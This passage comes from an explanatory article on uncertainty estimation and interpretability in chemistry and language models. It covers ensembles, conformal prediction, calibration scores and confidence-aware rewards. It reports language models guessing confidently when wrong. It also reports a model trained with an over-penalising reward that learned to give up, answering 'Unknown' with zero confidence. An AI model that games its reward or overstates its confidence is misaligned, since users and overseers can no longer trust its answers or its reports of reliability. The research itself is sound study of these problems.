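Even a pattern that holds in new data may not be causal. The Lamarr Institute's *Jürgen Bajorath Discusses the Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports the chemist's argument that computational predictions become scientific knowledge only when researchers can interpret them, confirm them by experiment and fit them into their biological context. A 2025 study by Bajorath's team of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, found that strong predictions in chemistry do not necessarily reflect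 an understanding of chemical relationships.

These checks become more important as hypotheses become easier to generate. Suppose a model produces 100 candidate patterns, of which 10 are real, and a test detects 80% of real patterns but also passes 5% of false ones. On average, 8 real patterns and 4.5 false ones will pass. If the model produces 1,000 candidates and still only 10 are real, the test will pass about 50 false patterns and the same 8 real ones. Applying a second, independent test with the same error rates to those that pass would leave about six real patterns and two or three false ones, but it would take additional work.

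If models produce hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, testing may limit the pace of research. Cheap preliminary tests can help scientists decide which hypotheses to test properly. Ludwig and Mullainathan's experiment with members of the public cost far less than a trial in real courtrooms would, and they argue that its results make such a trial more worthwhile.

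## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty estimation belongs to interpretability. The 2020 review that drew up the four aspects calls it another approach to interpreting a model. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that people who understand why a model behaved as it did may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Their example is a breast cancer model trained on few young patients. A wide margin of error on a young patient's result would warn the doctor about this gap, which an accurate explanation of the calculation might not reveal.

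A confidence figure does not show how the model reached its answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system in terms a human can understand. They think people need it when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, for instance because the developers overlooked a form of discrimination. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally.

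By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a confidence figure alone is not an interpretation, and the pneumonia model supports their view. The low risk it predicts for asthma patients could match the recorded death rate exactly, so a test of its uncertainty would not reveal a problem. A chemist still needs a confidence figure before acting on a prediction, which is reason enough to keep uncertainty estimation on a list of what people want from a model. The case for calling it interpretability is stronger when the estimate also indicates why the model is uncertain.

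### Unfamiliar compounds and noisy tests

Suppose the mutagenicity model returns 0.5 for two compounds. The first has a ring system that appears nowhere in the training data. The second resembles dozens of training compounds, but the laboratory test for compounds of this type comes out positive about half the time, even when repeated on the same sample. Uncertainty about the first compound is epistemic, meaning it comes from gaps in the training data, and the chemist can reduce it by testing related compounds. Uncertainty about the second is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the data. More results from the same test won't reduce it, though a more reliable test might.

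A common way to separate the two is to compare several models' predictions for the same compound. It uses entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction represents total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies represents the aleatoric part, and the difference, which comes from disagreement between the models, represents the epistemic part.

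| Compound | Two models' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy test | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar structure | 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In practice, estimates rarely separate the two kinds of uncertainty this cleanly. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) points out that the two estimates tend to be correlated because both come from the same predictions. If both models return 0.5 for the unfamiliar compound, for example, the formula counts their lack of knowledge as noise. Models can also share a mistake. If every model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, their predictions will agree, and their errors will look like noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally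 incomplete*, show that this kind of bias makes aleatoric estimates too high and epistemic estimates too low. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two standard ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, and neither worked.

Researchers can't normally check either estimate because they don't know the true values. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, solved this by keeping the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate a model's average prediction error across all the functions still plausible given the training data, which they used as the true epistemic uncertainty.

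Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. One method's two estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with each other, so the second added no information. Some correlation between the estimates is correct, however, because the true values can be correlated too. When Wizgall and colleagues defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the plausible functions, its true values had a correlation of 0.42 with the true noise. By that definition, the correlation between estimates is a less severe problem than earlier studies had suggested.

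*Structural Separation* proposes training one part of a network to predict errors that more data could remove, and a separate part to predict lasting ambiguity, such as disagreement between the people who labelled the data. On five benchmarks, this made the two estimates much less correlated without making the predictions worse.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The networks in an ensemble start from different random points, and developers can also train each one on a different random sample of the data. If five networks return 0.90, 0.85, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.88, the average is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.02. If they return 0.99, 0.97, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.84, the average is again 0.87, but the standard deviation is 0.14, so the chemist has more reason to test the compound before relying on the score.

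Bhatt and colleagues rank ensembles among the best methods for neural networks but also among the most computationally demanding, because five networks take five times as much computing to train and run as one. A version that needs less computing saves copies of one network at different points in its training and uses them as the ensemble. Ensembles typically fail when all the networks make the same mistake. For example, networks that learned the same quirk of the training data can agree closely and all be wrong.

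Bayesian methods start with a probability for every possible setting of a network's weights and use the training data to update those probabilities. The prediction for a new input x* is an average over all the settings:

p(y | x*) = ∫ p(y | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

Here w is a setting of the weights, D is the training data, and p(w | D) is the probability of that setting after the update. Epistemic uncertainty is high when plausible settings give different predictions. Researchers cannot calculate p(w | D) exactly for a large neural network, so they use approximations, and the more accurate ones generally take more computation.

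Dropout is one of the least computationally demanding methods. Developers often switch off a random share of a network's neurons at each step of training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. To estimate uncertainty, they keep doing this after training. They might run the same compound through the network 50 times, with different neurons switched off each time, and measure the spread of the predictions. This requires only one trained network, but each prediction takes 50 runs. The spread also depends on the share of neurons switched off, so it can be too wide or too narrow for reasons unrelated to the compound.

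A Gaussian process is a different type of Bayesian model with uncertainty built in. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and its predictions become less certain as inputs get further from the training data. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the true values in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues.

### Distance from the training data

Chemists often use a simpler method and check whether a new compound resembles the ones the model was trained on. They call the region of familiar compounds the model's applicability domain. Software compares the new compound with the training compounds and reports either the distance to the nearest one or only whether the new compound falls within a chosen limit. The comparison could use Tanimoto similarity, which was also used to show how new halicin's structure was. The check needs no extra training, but someone has to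 choose the features and the limit.

Distance doesn't measure noise. Nor does a short distance guarantee a reliable prediction, because at an activity cliff even a compound's closest neighbour can have a very different activity. Distances measured inside a neural network can also mislead, because training can lead the network to represent quite different inputs in almost the same way. An unfamiliar compound may then appear close to the training data.

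Wizgall and colleagues showed that how well epistemic uncertainty identifies unfamiliar data depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliarity. They trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. They measured how well the uncertainty separated red wines from white ones using AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data.

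| Method | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian process method (VLGP) | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Red wines are usually so far from white ones that distance alone identifies them. The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of features, as the classifier's score shows, but most methods hardly responded to them. The ensemble did best because its networks disagreed more about the red wines, though 0.67 is still a weak result. The first test alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the ensemble.

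### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees how often the true value will fall within the stated uncertainty, and it works with any trained model. Suppose a model predicts a compound's potency on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference, and a chemist wants an interval that contains the true potency 90% of the time. The chemist sets aside 99 tested compounds that the model didn't train on, called calibration cases, and calculates the size of the model's error on each.

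The chemist sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If that error is 0.6 and the model predicts 6.8 for a new compound, the interval runs from 6.2 to 7.4.

The new compound's error brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new compound from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and therefore no larger than the threshold, is 90%, though it can be higher if some errors are tied. For n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the kth smallest calibration error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

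For a yes-or-no prediction, the error score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the threshold is 0.70, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A mutagenicity score of 0.87 gives the single answer "mutagenic", while a score of 0.55 gives "mutagenic or harmless", so the chemist can't rule out either label at this level of reliability.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a bad model gets wide intervals. It does require exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 compounds is equally likely. Compounds drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but compounds from a new chemical family probably don't, and drug discovery often involves looking for compounds unlike those already tested.

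Coverage is also an average across compounds. If 80% of new compounds are familiar and their intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, overall coverage can be 90% even if coverage for the unfamiliar ones is only 70%. The average is taken over possible calibration samples too, so the coverage from any one sample can differ from 90%. With 99 calibration cases, a particular threshold's coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

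The main drawback is that the developer can't use the 99 compounds for training. The basic method also gives every compound the same margin of 0.6. To get wider intervals for compounds that are harder to predict, the developer can divide each error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions for that compound before sorting, then multiply the resulting threshold by the spread for the new compound.

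### Confidence in a language model's answer

A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.30 and "The capital is Paris" 0.15, the most likely wording gets only 0.50, although the three wordings of the same answer add up to 0.95. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the training that makes models follow instructions can also make token probabilities less reliable. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually determines the answer, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

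Many commercial models don't give users these probabilities, so people often ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models, all older than today's leading ones, with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

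Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found a more serious failure on scientific questions, where models trained to follow instructions stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong. Reasoning models did slightly better.

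Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) collects 50 answers, uses a language model to group those with the same meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If the largest group contains 35 of the 50 answers, the confidence is 70%.

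Semantic entropy uses all the groups instead of just the largest. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the probability in group k. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal probabilities, uses the share of the answers. One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the simpler version would give an entropy of 0.97 bits. If all ten were G12C in different words, it would be 0, and if all ten had different meanings, it would be 3.32.

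Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated from the wording alone. The models were open ones from 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters.

The method requires ten answers per question, plus the comparisons between them. It also depends on grouping the answers sensibly. In one case, the software separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A question with several right answers can also produce high entropy, even when all the model's answers are correct. Most importantly, the method can miss consistent errors. If a model learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

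### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training does little to reward language models for expressing uncertainty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a set of factual questions. One answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it would rank lower on accuracy despite making far fewer errors.

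Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward so that it also depends on the confidence the model states:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 when q is 0.7, but 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 when q is 1, so overconfidence lowers the reward. In general, if the model is right with probability p and q equals p, its average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

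The first term is essential. Without it, a model that had a 70% chance of being right and reported 70% confidence would earn −0.21 on average, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to exploit this. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions about a set of paragraphs from which they had removed some of the evidence. The table shows its accuracy.

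| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| c − (q − c)² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| c − 2(q − c)² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| −(q − c)² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the honest model's average reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then gets a higher reward by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Its accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, and by the end of training with rewards like this, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

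Using the balanced reward, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reasoning training. Its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar improvement from confidence training, from 0.383 to 0.049, and suggests that training taught the model to report an internal signal of its reliability that it already had. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

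The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six datasets that Damani and colleagues had not used for training, the gap was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's 0.46 but still large. When they asked the same question repeatedly, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

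## How uncertainty estimates are scored and used

Uncertainty estimation is the easiest of the four aspects to score, because testers can check the estimates against actual outcomes, such as laboratory results. They have no such test for whether a justification is good enough. But they need more than one score for uncertainty, because estimates can be right on average without helping anyone decide which predictions to trust.

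### Calibration error

To calculate a calibration error, testers group predictions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that turned out right:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, and 48 of those are correct. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 22 of those are correct.

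| Stated confidence | Predictions | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | 70% | | 0.08 |

The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. The formula ignores direction, so an underconfident model could have the same error.

Some of the 0.08 may be due to chance. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the share right among forty predictions at 60% would vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 10-point gap in the larger group is harder to attribute to chance. Grouping by equal ranges of confidence can also make the result noisier, because some groups may be nearly empty. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson et al., 2025) avoids this by sorting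 the predictions into ten groups with equal numbers of predictions.

Suppose a second model also gets 70 of the 100 right but assigns 70% confidence to every prediction. Its calibration error is 0, but its confidence scores don't help the chemist tell which 30 predictions to doubt. Testers can detect this with AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The second model's AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, while the first model's is 0.64.

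### The Brier score

The Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues used in *ConfidenceBench*, is the average squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome c (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The table adds a third model, which is the first model with its stated confidence corrected to match its record.

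| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.202 |
| Always 70% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 80% or 55% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.195 |

The overconfident model gets a better Brier score than the one that always states 70%, because its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones outweighs its poor calibration. A model also gets its best average Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. Calibration error lacks this property, and Friesacher and colleagues warn that the model with an error of 0 isn't necessarily the best.

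Developers often make the kind of correction in the last row by temperature scaling, which divides the raw score by a number called the temperature. The earlier mutagenicity formula turned a raw score of 1.9 into a probability of 0.87. With a temperature of 2, the score becomes 0.95 and the probability becomes 0.72. Developers choose the temperature that works best on set-aside cases. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the predictions, so it can improve calibration but not AUC.

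### Intervals and the option to decline

When a model predicts a quantity, such as a compound's potency, testers check coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage, so testers must also report the width. The interval score combines the two, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the true value falls outside. An interval from 6.2 to 7.4 scores 1.2 if the true potency is 7.0, and 1.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.2 if it is 7.5. An interval from 0 to 14 would almost always contain the true value, but it would score 14.

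A model that may decline to answer needs a different test, called selective prediction. Testers set a minimum confidence, let the model decline every question below it, and report the share it answered and its accuracy on those. If the overconfident model above answers only when it states 90%, its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but it answers 60 of the 100 questions. Selective prediction depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a badly calibrated model can still do well. The model that always states 70% gives every question the same confidence, so those values can't be used to choose which questions to decline.

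Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, found that a method can pass this test on one dataset and fail it on another. They trained a network to predict the size of its own errors. In one dataset, software had used a simple rule to calculate each molecule's lipophilicity, its tendency to dissolve in fat. The most confident quarter of the network's predictions on that dataset had a typical error 75% below that of the whole test set. On laboratory measurements of lipophilicity, the most confident quarter had a larger error than the whole set. Those measurements were noisy and covered a narrow range, so Hirschfeld and colleagues did not expect any method to do well on them.

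### Good averages and bad subgroups

A low calibration error can hide poor results for unfamiliar compounds, just as average coverage can. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 predictions and is right about 48 of 50 familiar compounds but only 32 of 50 unfamiliar ones, its calibration error is 0. Hirschfeld and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own measure of calibration, which can give a perfect score to a method that is overconfident about half of the molecules and underconfident about the rest. Testers can score each subgroup separately, but they have to know which subgroups matter, and each contains fewer cases.

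Calibration can also deteriorate after testing, as chemists move on to new compounds. Friesacher and colleagues studied this with 15 assays (laboratory tests) from a pharmaceutical company. They divided each assay's results into five periods by date and trained models on the first one, two or three periods. They used the next period to select and recalibrate the models and the one after that to test them. Seven assays measured activity against a particular project's protein, and eight measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity. In the project assays, the structures tested and the share of compounds with the desired activity changed more over time, probably because chemists tried one series of related compounds after another.

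On the general assays, an ensemble of 25 networks was among the best-calibrated methods in 13 of 24 comparisons, while a single plain network was among the best in only 5. On the project assays, where the compounds had changed most, the ensemble was among the best in 13 of 21 comparisons and the plain network in 11. The ensemble therefore had little advantage where disagreement between networks ought to be most useful. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that the methods work poorly when the share of active compounds changes.

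Recalibrating the ensemble improved it on 8 of the 15 assays, but the benefit shrank as the test compounds became less like those used for recalibration. A method's success in one period was also a poor predictor of its success in the next. Only 4 of the 15 assays had a method that was among the best calibrated in all three comparisons.

Models aren't always overconfident on data unlike their training data. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) tested models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. On such data, the models had much larger calibration errors, but their intervals seemed too wide. Recalibration by conformal prediction reduced the calibration error for a method based on distance from the training data, but made little difference or made things worse for two other methods.

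### Comparisons of methods on molecules

Hirschfeld and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates from ensembles, distances, networks that predict their own errors, and networks whose learned features are passed to a second model. No method was best on all five datasets, and the ranking also depended on the score used. They warned that testing on a single dataset could lead to completely wrong conclusions about which method was better. They tentatively recommended feeding a network's learned features into a random forest and using the disagreement between its trees as the uncertainty estimate. Ordinary ensembles tended to underestimate their errors.

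The newest large comparison is more favourable to ensembles. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, tested eleven methods on 22 public datasets, each with between 475 and 13,094 compounds, about toxicity and how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs. They recalibrated every method on compounds they had set aside, and averaged each result over 250 tests with different divisions of the compounds and different starting points for the models. The table gives the average rank of five of the methods (1 is best, 11 is worst).

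| Method | Accuracy of predictions (22 datasets) | Brier score (13) | 90% interval score (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks with dropout | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Ten plain networks | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| LightGBM | 6.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| One network with dropout | 7.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| One plain network | 8.7 | 8.4 | 10.3 |

Combining ten networks with dropout gave the best average rank on all three measures, but its lead over the other ensembles could be due to chance. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, came last in accuracy on at least one dataset but ranked first on more datasets than any other method, in accuracy and in Brier score. A laboratory with a single assay may therefore be better off with LightGBM. Fredsgaard and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method compare it with both LightGBM and the dropout ensemble.

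LightGBM's good interval scores are surprising because it supplied no uncertainty estimate for individual compounds. The researchers gave all its predictions in a dataset the same margin (on a logarithmic scale for some datasets). Its predictions were presumably accurate enough to make up for this, so a method can get a good interval score without distinguishing compounds that are hard to predict from easy ones.

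Recalibration may explain part of the difference from 2020, since it can correct an ensemble that consistently underestimates its errors. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) also describes ensembles as a strong practical baseline. But smaller comparisons are unreliable. When Fredsgaard and colleagues used only one test set and one starting point, they found the same winner as in all 250 tests just 37% of the time for accuracy, 20% for the Brier score and 39% for the interval score.

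### Language models that guess

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that such guessing persists partly because of how developers score models. "I don't know" earned no credit on nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. On the tenth, it could earn partial credit, but possibly less than an answer containing made-up facts.

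They also point to OpenAI's older GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning. The initial training penalises a model when its probabilities don't match how often things occur in the text. If making all its probabilities slightly less extreme would reduce the penalty, the model tends to learn to do that. Later training may not have this effect.

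Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model with probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. The researchers want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test for made-up answers has little influence if all the prominent ones reward guessing.

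AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong ones lower it by the same amount, and declining leaves it unchanged. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, above which answering raises the expected score. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. That implies they answered about 39% and 49% of all the questions wrongly, for index scores of about 0 and −10. Only three models scored above 0 when the benchmark came out.

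Newer models answer more questions correctly but still often guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

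A model with a rate of 59% that answered half of the questions correctly would give about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, not 59. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate is only informative alongside accuracy. 0% is also the wrong target for a model that knows a lot, because answering raises its expected score on the index whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and some of those answers will be wrong. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%.

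### What people make of stated confidence

Even a well-calibrated model is of limited use if people can't tell how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell, using 301 participants and three older language models. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to the answer, and then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

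| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did so only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This overestimate may be exaggerated because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The two models were right only about half the time, less often than people used to better performance would have expected.

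In another experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the model's wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at recognising right answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The wording could also be misleading. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about the correct answer that two carts stuck together after a collision have the same velocity, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

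Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were better calibrated than with the original explanations and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or run a test.

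People can see a prediction set instead of a probability. The set lists every answer that conformal prediction can't rule out. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a preregistered trial in which people did a difficult task with no help, with a fixed number of the model's top answers, or with a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer equally often by design, but a conformal set is longer when the model is less certain, so its length also indicates the model's uncertainty. The trial found that conformal sets improved people's decisions.

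*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best decision for someone holding a prediction set is not well defined, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly to calculate expected payoffs. In the earlier payoff example, a compound was worth making if its chance of being active was above 29%. A probability of 35% is enough to decide to make it, but a set containing both "active" and "inactive" isn't, because the chance could be above or below 29%. The set is more useful to a chemist who can choose between the two using information about the compound that the model didn't have.

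## Why the measurements disagree

Testers can check a model's stated confidence against laboratory results, but no laboratory can supply the correct explanation for a score of 0.87. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, describe how this affects measurement. A model makes a prediction, a method explains it, and a metric scores the explanation. Because testers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, they can't tell whether the metric's score is right either. Planting a known rule in the data helps only if the network learns that rule, and the networks of McCloskey and colleagues often learned something else.

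Testers measure a property that a good explanation should have. For example, they check whether removing the inputs that the explanation scores highest changes the model's output. Which explanation does best can depend on the property measured, even when everyone knows exactly how the model works.

### One model, three correct scores

Suppose a model returns 1 if a compound has a nitro group, an aromatic amine or both, and 0 otherwise. A chemist enters a compound that has both.

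| Procedure | Nitro group | Amine | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one group from the compound | 0 | 0 | Would the prediction change without this group? |
| Add one group to a compound with neither | 1 | 1 | Is this group enough on its own? |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the total should this group get? |

Removing either group alone leaves the output at 1, because the other group is enough to produce it. Adding either group to an empty compound raises the output from 0 to 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever group comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each group's average contribution is 0.5.

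All three rows are correct. A chemist who wants to make this compound safe needs the first row, which shows that removing one group won't be enough, while a chemist deciding whether to avoid nitro groups in future designs needs the second. Only the Shapley values add up to the total change in output, but neither chemist can use them to decide what to do. A model that added 0.5 for each group would have the same Shapley values, but removing one group would halve its output.

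Metrics for explanations have the same problem. A metric that compares scores with the effect of removing one input at a time will favour the scores of zero, while one that adds inputs to an empty case will favour the scores of one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks contain many cases of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the result. If researchers disable one pathway and another compensates, they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing.

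### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of the data scientists accepted that the raw numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They were concerned about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

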